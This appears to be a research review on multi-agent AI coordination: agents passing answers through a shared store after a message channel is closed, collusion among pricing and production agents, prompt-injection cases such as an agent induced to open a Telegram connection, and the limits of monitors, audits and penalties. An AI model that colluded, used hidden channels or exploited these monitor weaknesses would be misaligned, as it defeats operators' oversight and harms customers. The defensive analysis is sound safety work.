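The opening prices in Lee's study are the clearest sign of focal points in these markets. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude sellers at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Most groups then moved down towards about 2.05, the most profitable price for four sellers. But 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, where so many customers left that each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as stable cooperation that none had reason to abandon, although any of them could have earned more by cutting its price.

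## Experiments on shared storage as a communication channel

Agents that work on the same files can see unfinished code, notes, task lists and saved results, which is much more than the prices that sellers can see without exchanging messages. If an operator closes the message channel between such agents, they may coordinate through the shared storage instead.

### From termite nests to task lists

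In 1959, the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy", from the Greek for "sign" and "work", to mean coordination through traces. He used it to explain how termites build large nests without a plan or a supervisor. A termite drops a pellet of soil, and the growing pile makes other termites more likely to drop theirs in the same place.

Some computer models of nest building assume that termites mark their pellets with a "cement pheromone". In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (2024), Facchini, Rathery and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak. They gave termites a damp clay disc with unmarked pellets and small clay pillars or walls. The termites picked up pellets from all over the disc but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the disc's edge, where water evaporates fastest. A half-built pillar can therefore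 attract more building even if no termite has added a signal to it.

*Ledger-State Stigmergy* distinguishes such traces, where the work itself prompts the next action, from separate markers such as an ant's pheromone trail. Software agents use both. An empty function prompts an agent to fill it in, while a "claimed" label beside a task is a marker. An operator can remove the labels, but agents building a program together still need to see its code.

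### Four agents and a scratch store

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated organised through a shared medium. This incident led Abrahamsson and colleagues to run their experiment with a shared store that each agent took to be its own.

Each run had four agents, all copies of one model. An agent could list the names of entries in the store, read one, write one, or submit its final answer. Entries did not show which agent had written them. Two of the agents, the pair, each held half of one calculation, and the other two had ordinary arithmetic problems.

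In one run with GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298 to get C_B, and agent 2 had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A. Both had to report C_A times C_B. The run took less than three minutes:

1. All four agents listed the store and found it empty.
2. Agent 0 saved C_B = 34 and agent 2 saved C_A = 39. Agents 1 and 3 were working on different number sequences, but both saved their answers as "eighth_term", so agent 3's 77 replaced agent 1's 52.
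3. Agents 0 and 2 listed the store again and saw the new names.
4. Agent 0 read C_A and agent 2 read C_B.
5. Both listed the store once more and submitted 34 × 39 = 1,326, the right answer.

Meanwhile, agent 1 read "eighth_term", got 77, noted that this was wrong and submitted its own answer of 52.

The table shows how often each model did these things in the original experiment. It leaves out runs that technical faults spoiled.

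| Model | Valid runs | One or both of the pair saved something | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
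| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed mainly in whether they saved anything. Nearly all of them looked in the store, and an agent that saw another agent's entry listed there almost always went on to read one. A model that saves nothing may still use what it finds. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved a result in 100 runs, but when the researchers put the partner's number in the store beforehand, the pair got the right answer in all 50 runs.

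### A private store and a second look

To check that sharing the store mattered, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each Astra agent a private store and left the prompts and tools unchanged. Runs in which both agents in the pair were right fell from 49 of 50 to 0 of 50, and from 47 of 50 to 0 of 50 in a second version of the experiment. At least one agent still saved a result in every run. The agents used the store more often because they kept checking for a number that was never there.

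The prompts had also included the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which an Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Each agent in the pair looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner typically saved a result one step later. In the original version, 99 of the 100 agents looked again after that when they had the instruction, and none did when they lacked it. Without the instruction, the pair also saved a result in only 28 of 50 runs, instead of all 50.

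An operator might add a sentence like this just to make agents more careful, and accidentally open a channel between them. Leaving the sentence out is a weak safeguard, since a different prompt or a longer task could give agents another reason to look.

### How well the result replicated

A second researcher from the same group built the other version from a written protocol, without seeing the original code or results. Before exchanging results, each side sent the other a hash of its files, a short value computed from their contents that would have revealed any later change.

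With the original prompts, most models behaved much as before. GPT-5.4 Mini agents read each other's entries in only 7 of 28 valid runs, compared with 26 of 49 in the original. Badly formatted replies invalidated 49 of GPT-5.4's 50 runs, so its results are inconclusive.

The researcher had first tried a different wording, which told each agent that it didn't have the other number. Astra agents then read each other's entries in 41 of 50 runs, but both agents were right in only 13. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped out because the new software rejected any reply with text before the command. Some models also ran with less reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much the wording mattered. The evidence that the answers travelled through the store is much stronger than the evidence for any particular success rate.

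### Reading an entry doesn't prove an intention to communicate

When one agent reads another's entry, information passes between them, and the private-store test shows that this information changed the agents' answers. Neither result shows that an agent wrote an entry for someone else to read.

Some reads were accidental, like agent 1's. With the replicator's wording, GPT-5 Nano agents read each other's entries in 17 runs. In 15 of these, they were only rereading entries under names they had used themselves, often "calc" or "temp", after another agent had overwritten the value. The two agents in a pair never both got the right answer in the same run.

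Abrahamsson and colleagues also searched the agents' recorded reasoning. Of 381 agents in the pairs that read another's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker or process, and none of those 21 ran Astra. The tasks named C_A and C_B, so an agent could look up the missing number without reasoning about who had supplied it.

Astra agents saved results as often in a private store as in a shared one, which the researchers treat as evidence that the agents weren't trying to signal. But an agent couldn't tell whether a store was private or shared when it first wrote to it. An agent that hoped for a reader would have saved its result in either case, so the comparison can't show whether agents meant to signal. Their intention may not matter much for security, because a false or malicious entry can affect its reader whatever the writer intended.

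### Coding agents that watch a shared document

Designers also use shared storage for coordination on purpose. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) describes a system in which one agent outlines a small web application and marks each missing piece. Up to five other agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, then fill in the pieces. To claim one, an agent writes its ID in an "assigned to" field, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the field again. If its ID is still there, it starts work. The agents can also watch each other's code appear, skip finished pieces and use matching names.

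The shared document is a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), so all copies become identical once they have received the same edits. If two agents claim a piece at once, every copy settles on the same winner. This prevents duplicate work only if the agents wait long enough to see who won. Pugachev reports a median update delay of 50 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 200 milliseconds, so two agents could sometimes start on the same piece. Elsewhere the paper gives a delay of under 10 milliseconds, which would make this rare.

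The next table compares agents working in parallel with agents working one after another, with 50 runs of each per task.

| Task | Time in sequence (seconds) | Time in parallel (seconds) | Change in time | Change in code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 45.5 | 35.9 | −21% | −11% |
| Registration form | 56.1 | 52.2 | −7% | +10% |
| Markdown editor | 69.3 | 64.3 | −7% | −12% |
| Dashboard | 64.4 | 83.2 | +29% | +98% |
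| Pomodoro timer | 56.3 | 76.5 | +36% | +82% |
| Algorithm visualiser | 66.4 | 92.6 | +39% | +189% |

Parallel work was slower on the three tasks where the agents wrote far more code. Pugachev points out that the parallel agents were faster per character on five of the six tasks. But no one had asked for the extra code, and the dashboard still took 29% longer to finish.

Edits never needed merging by hand, but agents still declared the same thing twice or used incompatible types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and put the rate of such conflicts at 5 to 10%. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5 to 10%. Giving closely linked files to the same agent may help. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) reports better speed, cost and quality from a system that did this and used a shared task list.

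To avoid repeating work, agents need to see which tasks are finished as well as claim tasks. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) simulated 32 simple programs, not language models, choosing from a pool of tasks. Without coordination, 78% of the completed work repeated a task another program had already done. Requiring programs to claim a task before starting it lowered this share only to 64%, because a program could still redo a task after its first owner had finished. When the programs could also see which tasks were finished, the share fell to zero.

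### Finished work compared with messages

Both of Pugachev's modes used the shared document, so that experiment can't show whether a document can replace messages. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They gave two coding agents separate requests that needed conflicting changes to the same code, although one program could satisfy both.

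Pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents that worked at the same time, unaware of each other, satisfied both requests in 16% of cases. When they could exchange messages, the rate was 20 to 32%, depending on the system. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, without messages, the rate was 54%, not far below the 62% for a single agent given both requests. Working in sequence this way also cost less than messaging.

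Timing was part of the problem with messages. Agents left about a third of them unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their own first edit. When agents take turns, the second agent can see the first one's finished code from the start. But taking turns also prevents simultaneous edits, so the whole gain can't be credited to the trace. Taking turns is also slow, since the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

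Showing agents more of each other's work sometimes made coordination worse. When the second agent could see the history of edits as well as the current code, overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of handovers. The agents often seemed to treat their partner's edits as failed attempts at their own task.

### How much a shared store can carry

One advantage of a shared store is that an operator can record everything agents do with it. Sarkar's system keeps a permanent entry for each claim, comment and status change, along with its author. Abrahamsson and colleagues suggest watching for reads of another agent's entry, excluding names that the reader itself has used. An operator can log messages just as well, so this is mainly a reason to prefer a monitored store to an unmonitored one.

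An operator can also restrict what agents write. For example, the maintenance robots' job list could accept only "open", "claimed" or "done". An attacker could then send false information but no new task, as with the fixed fields in car-to-car messages. Two agents could still use the list to collude if they share a code and can set the statuses freely. Twenty jobs with three possible statuses each have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, enough to encode a price or any six-letter word. Software that lets agents change only the jobs they have claimed would reduce how much they could encode.

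Letting agents write free text in shared storage removes most of the protection. Mediratta and colleagues tested several message channels, including a shared file to which agents added notes, and separate inboxes did not work significantly better than the file. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), agents claim approaches by creating numbered folders, but they also publish findings in a shared log. The log can carry anything a message can, including an instruction an agent picked up from a poisoned web page. File and folder names need limits too, as the empty file in the AI Village showed.

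A rule that agents should ignore instructions in what they read is hard to apply when they use shared storage to decide what to do. The agents in *Instant Software Factories* (2026) have this rule, but they coordinate through a board of reported problems and proposed fixes, where a planted problem report may look much like a real one.

Stored text can also outlast the agent that wrote it. *SMSR* (2026) warns that agents treat retrieved memories as examples to follow, so one user's entry in a shared memory can affect everyone who uses it later. Unlike pheromone trails, which evaporate, files stay until someone deletes them. Pugachev's system releases abandoned claims after two minutes, and an operator could make notes expire similarly. Expiry would limit how long a planted note could spread, but B would also lose A's warning that bay 1 is flooded.

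*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes admitting only structured entries to the memory that agents trust, and accepts that this limits what they can express. For example, agent A could warn agent B by ticking a "flooded" box instead of writing a sentence, but only if the designer had anticipated floods.

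## Proposals to restrict or monitor messages between agents

An operator can restrict or monitor messages between agents without blocking them all. It can limit which agents write to each other, require a set message format, verify each message's sender, or let agents write freely and check what they write. Each option prevents some failures but may cause others.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the summary in *Institutional AI*. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals act in ways that don't fit together. In conflict their goals clash, and in collusion they cooperate when they shouldn't. The report also lists seven risk factors that can underlie these failures, including unequal information, difficulty making binding promises, and the way agents are connected.

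Blocking messages between agents makes explicit collusion harder and removes one route for attacks. But it leaves agents knowing different things, which can cause miscoordination. It also prevents them from making promises that might end a conflict, such as the truce Anthropic's agents agreed to.

### No message channel

Banning messages between agents blocks planted instructions and price-fixing proposals sent as messages, but it hurts coordination most when an agent discovers something its partners need. Several of the coding and market experiments compared agents with and without messages, but none measured how far an attack would spread.

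Reid and colleagues advise organisations to use a fixed sequence of model calls instead of autonomous agents when the task allows it, which leaves much less for agents to coordinate. They don't recommend closing the channel between agents as a general measure.

Removing an agent's messaging tool may not stop it from exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used a prompt injection to make an agent built on the open-source OpenClaw framework add a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues suggest letting agents connect only to an approved list of services. An agent should also treat any web address that an outsider supplies as information, not as an instruction to connect.

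### Only permitted pairs

If six agents can all write to each other, 15 pairs can exchange messages. If one agent is an orchestrator and the other five can write only to it, the number of pairs falls to five. A hijacked worker can then reach another worker only through the orchestrator, so the operator has one place to check.

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise operators to keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each agent's identity to approved roles, and refuse access to any agent that isn't listed. They also recommend putting high-risk agents in separate parts of the network, so that an attacker who takes over one can't easily move to the next. Jing and colleagues add that the operator should divide the agents' memory as well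 as their messages, because two agents that can't write to each other might still read the same poisoned note.

Information that has to pass through an orchestrator can arrive late or distorted, and the orchestrator becomes a more valuable target. Workers also lose the chance to check a claim with another agent. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for detecting collusion within a team, therefore recommends keeping some links so that agents can cross-check each other.

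Another experiment tested how false claims spread on different networks. Agents had to schedule meetings while several hostile agents kept repeating that one of the others was away all week. The networks included a chain, a star with one agent in the middle, and one in which everyone could talk to everyone. On most of them, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of hostile agents, so limiting who could talk to whom did not reliably contain it. The claim affected the schedule less than it affected what agents believed.

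Which agents an attacker controls can matter more than how many. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told groups of agents to sabotage the team and accept harm to themselves. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources did more damage than groups of only department agents, which had fewer ways to do harm. An operator with limited time could start by restricting the agents that control shared resources.

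### Fixed message formats

A fixed format can improve coordination as well as limit attacks. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent can see that two fields are empty and ask about them.

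Restricting messages between agents to a form with only dates, numbers and set options keeps out planted instructions, but it also keeps out unexpected news. Adding a box for "other comments" would let both back in.

When several companies' agents share a platform, Reid and colleagues want the platform to enforce the format. They accept that companies may still interpret the same field differently. For example, one might enter the day goods leave the warehouse as the "delivery date", while another enters the day they arrive. The companies therefore need to agree on definitions too.

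Reid and colleagues rank fixed formats among the most effective controls, but their evidence is indirect. They cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, and GitHub engineers who blamed unreliable handoffs on a lack of structure. This shows that communication often fails, but not how many of those failures a fixed format would prevent.

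They also suggest a compromise, having software reword each message before passing it on. This can break an attack that depends on exact wording, but it won't help much against a plainly stated request, since an accurate paraphrase of "send me the password" is still a request for the password. Reid and colleagues would therefore give the job of rewording untrusted text to an agent with no other permissions.

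### Authenticated and logged free text

Agents may need to prove who they are even if there are no limits on what they can write to each other. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" in its first list for AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe the danger as fake messages that "misdirected entire clusters" of agents. They name an actual incident for six of the ten risks, but not for this one. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes the problem to unauthenticated or unprotected messages.

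The six agencies recommend mutual TLS, a standard method in which two agents check each other's digital certificates and encrypt their connection before exchanging messages. This stops an outsider from impersonating an agent or altering its messages on the way, but it does not stop an attacker who has hijacked a real agent or stolen its keys.

The agencies also expect mutual TLS to provide non-repudiation, meaning that an agent's owner can't later deny that the agent sent a message, but mutual TLS alone doesn't provide this. Once the connection is open, both sides hold the keys that protect it, so either could have fabricated a recorded message. Proving authorship to a third party requires the sender to sign each message.

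Messages also need protection after they arrive. Reid and colleagues describe a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. A separate investigation found that anybody could edit existing posts without logging in. An attacker could therefore change a post after an operator had checked it and approved it for its agents to read.

The agencies recommend logging everything agents send each other in a single record that the agents can't alter. They warn that such records become very large and that much of the content is repetitive or irrelevant. A log can also look normal during an attack. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust it. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to rewrite contracts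 and approve payments. The log records these as permitted actions by a trusted agent.

Recording where each piece of text came from would make this easier to trace. Reid and colleagues recommend labelling text with its origin when it enters the system and keeping the label through every handoff. Keeping labels accurate is difficult when agents summarise what they read, because one sentence of a summary can combine the owner's instruction with an attacker's. Jing and colleagues want researchers to test whether such labels survive summarising. They also report that research on isolating agents from each other is less systematic than research on attacks by users or through web pages.

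Their definition of isolation allows messages, but each connection has a contract that specifies how much trust, authority and capability a message can carry, and what stored information it can affect. A message breaks isolation only if it exceeds the contract. In the plant, B could accept "bay 1 is flooded" from A as a report but refuse "unlock the gate" as an order. This reduces coordination only a little, because A can still describe anything it finds. Enforcing the contract is harder, because the software has to tell a report from an order in ordinary prose, and a false report can be as harmful as an order.

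Signatures combined with records of origin worked well in Paul and Nandy's attack experiment, but only against a fixed set of attacks.

### Open messages with audits

The least restrictive option is to let agents talk freely and have a person or program review the conversation. This barely reduces the agents' ability to coordinate, but it blocks harm only if the reviewer spots a problem and intervenes in time. Reid and colleagues recommend reviewing agents' messages along with their recorded reasoning. Harmful coordination can leave no obvious sign in text, so auditors also need to look at what agents do.

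Nakamura and colleagues measure both. Their agents work on tasks such as assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. A language model, GPT-5.4, reads the messages and scores them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The researchers measure actions by calculating each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by acting differently while everyone else did the same:

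regret = best reward available to the agent − reward it received

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected group

If two suspected agents each missed out on 1 point and the others missed out on 4 points on average, the coalition advantage is 3. Together, the measures can distinguish agents that plan to collude and do it, agents that plan to collude but don't, and agents that favour each other in their actions although their messages look innocent. The auditor has to know which agents to suspect and has to know the exact rewards, which are rarely available outside a simulation.

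In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel but didn't tell them to collude. They tested 19 models both this way and with all messages public. The private channel raised the coalition advantage in 11 models and the message score by at least one point in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their combined reward, both measures rose this much in 15 models.

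Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being told to, but the count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of 19 would go up about 32% of the time. At least 15 would go up only about 1% of the time, so the result for agents with instructions to collude is much stronger. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of secrecy. In one sample message from a pair without such instructions, an agent claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which a helpful teammate might also write.

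The researchers then tested an audit on agents they had told to collude. A second copy of the agents' model, GPT-5.4 Mini, read the private messages and reported suspicious ones on the public board. Over 40 pairs of runs, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.71 to 6.06.

This audit would be difficult to use unchanged in an ordinary team. It flagged any private agreement about who would take which task, whether or not the agreement hurt anyone. Coding agents routinely make such agreements to avoid editing the same lines. The test also compared an audited private channel only with an unaudited one, so it can't show whether auditing works as well as closing the channel.

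Checking facts may work better than judging motives. In the meeting task, Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a reliable record of when the absent colleague was really free. The hostile agents lied about as often as before, but the number of agents that believed them fell from 8 of 40 to none. Removing the wall in Cat and Dog protects Bob in the same way. This protection requires a trustworthy record, which won't exist for something only one agent has seen.

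### Penalties for what agents do

Operators can also leave messages alone and penalise harmful results. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this on firms run by language models that had no message channel. Lee cited these experiments as evidence that enforcement works better than a ban in the prompt.

Two firms each chose how much to make of two products. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than the other firm could, and a product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The researchers wanted to stop the firms from dividing the market by each taking over one product.

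They governed the firms with a governance graph, a published diagram of each firm's possible statuses and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can move to warned, fined and then suspended. The system has three parts:

- **Monitoring.** An ordinary program checks the firms' output every round. It looks for sudden changes in the same direction, output that stays unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
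- **Sanctions.** Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed number of rounds, such as five.
- **Recovery.** Warnings and suspensions expire. A firm can earn a credit for two consecutive rounds of improvement and use it to reduce a fine.

Each firm receives a notice every round with its status and advice on how to recover. A second program applies the penalties and records every decision in a log that nobody can edit. Neither program uses a language model, so a firm can't avoid a fine by arguing against it.

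The designers reasoned that a firm will obey if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection is at least as large as the gain from colluding. For example, if collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and the program detects it half the time, the penalty must be at least $600. The deterrent doesn't depend on the firm accepting that collusion is wrong.

The researchers compared this system with two alternatives, having no rules and having a written ban in the prompt. They ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. They rated each run from 0 to 4 for how far the firms had divided the market.

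| Version | Average rating | Runs rated 3 or 4 | Runs rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

The graph lowered the rating for all six combinations of models. The ban made little difference overall, though with two GPT-5 Mini firms the average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Keppo and colleagues found that a simple ban worked very well on GPT-5 Mini in a market where sellers set prices, so the effect of a ban seems to depend on the market or the wording. The programs also had to keep intervening, with 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. Only 9 of the 90 runs had no warning or penalty.

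The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because firms under the graph also received new, specific feedback every round, while firms under the ban read the same text each time. A version with the notices but no fines would separate the effect of the feedback from that of the penalties.

It is also unclear whether customers benefited. In the 2024 experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues copied, firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The published demand formula (price = 100 − total output ÷ 2) gives a price of 57.5 for that output. Under standard competition, firms would make about 47 and 27 units, for a price of 63.3. The divided market would therefore get the worst possible rating even though its customers would pay less. The reported profit figures don't resolve this, because they appear to compare profit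 from a whole run with competitive profit from a single round.

The program that issues fines bases them on concentration and specialisation, the same two features used in the rating. Firms could therefore learn to stay just inside the limits without competing any harder, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. The rules would also need rewriting for a team that is supposed to cooperate, such as two repair robots whose owner wants each to specialise in one machine.

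### Keeping a monitored channel or closing it

The strongest argument for keeping a channel is that agents sometimes know things their partners can't find out any other way. If A can't tell B which bay is dry, B has to guess. A channel also leaves a record. After an accident, investigators can see what A told B and when, and correct the agent or rule at fault. If an operator closes the channel, agents may coordinate through something nobody is recording, as they did in the shared-store experiment.

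The strongest argument for closing the message channel between agents is that the protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Suppose agents send 10,000 messages a day, of which five are malicious. A monitor that catches 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 100 false alarms and four or five real ones each day. Reviewers may soon stop looking closely. Agents also work faster than people can read, so a reviewer may find a dangerous message only after an agent has acted on it, for example by making a payment.

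Using a language model as the monitor helps with speed but adds other problems. The monitor reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to inject instructions into the monitor too. It may also make the same mistakes as the agents, especially if it is a copy of the same model. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

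Reid and colleagues point out that companies usually profit when their pricing agents collude, so companies have little reason to search their own logs. The researchers want shared marketplaces to require monitoring and to watch for suspicious patterns across all sellers. This would address part of the problem, but only in markets where someone has the authority to impose such rules.

Supporters of monitoring would need to show that it works against attackers who know about the monitor and adapt to it. They should report how many attacks it misses, how many harmless messages it flags, and how long it takes to intervene. They would also need to compare a monitored team with one whose agents can't exchange messages, on tasks where agents hold different information. If the monitored team doesn't complete more of the work, there is little reason to accept the extra risk of allowing messages.

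Supporters of blocking messages between agents would need to show that this reduces harm rather than just moving it to files, prices or outside services. They would need to count the work that fails because agents couldn't share what they knew. They should also test limiting messages to a fixed format, since a few numbers or preset options might provide most of the benefit with much less risk.

How good a monitor has to be depends on the damage an attack could do. Suppose messages save $20 on each job and an attacker targets one job in 1,000. If a successful attack costs $50,000, the attacks would cost an average of $50 per job if they all succeeded. Keeping the channel is then worthwhile if it raises the attackers' success rate by less than 40 percentage points. If a successful attack costs $5 million, the limit is 0.4 points. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.4% of attacks get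 through, researchers would have to try about 750 attacks and see every one fail.
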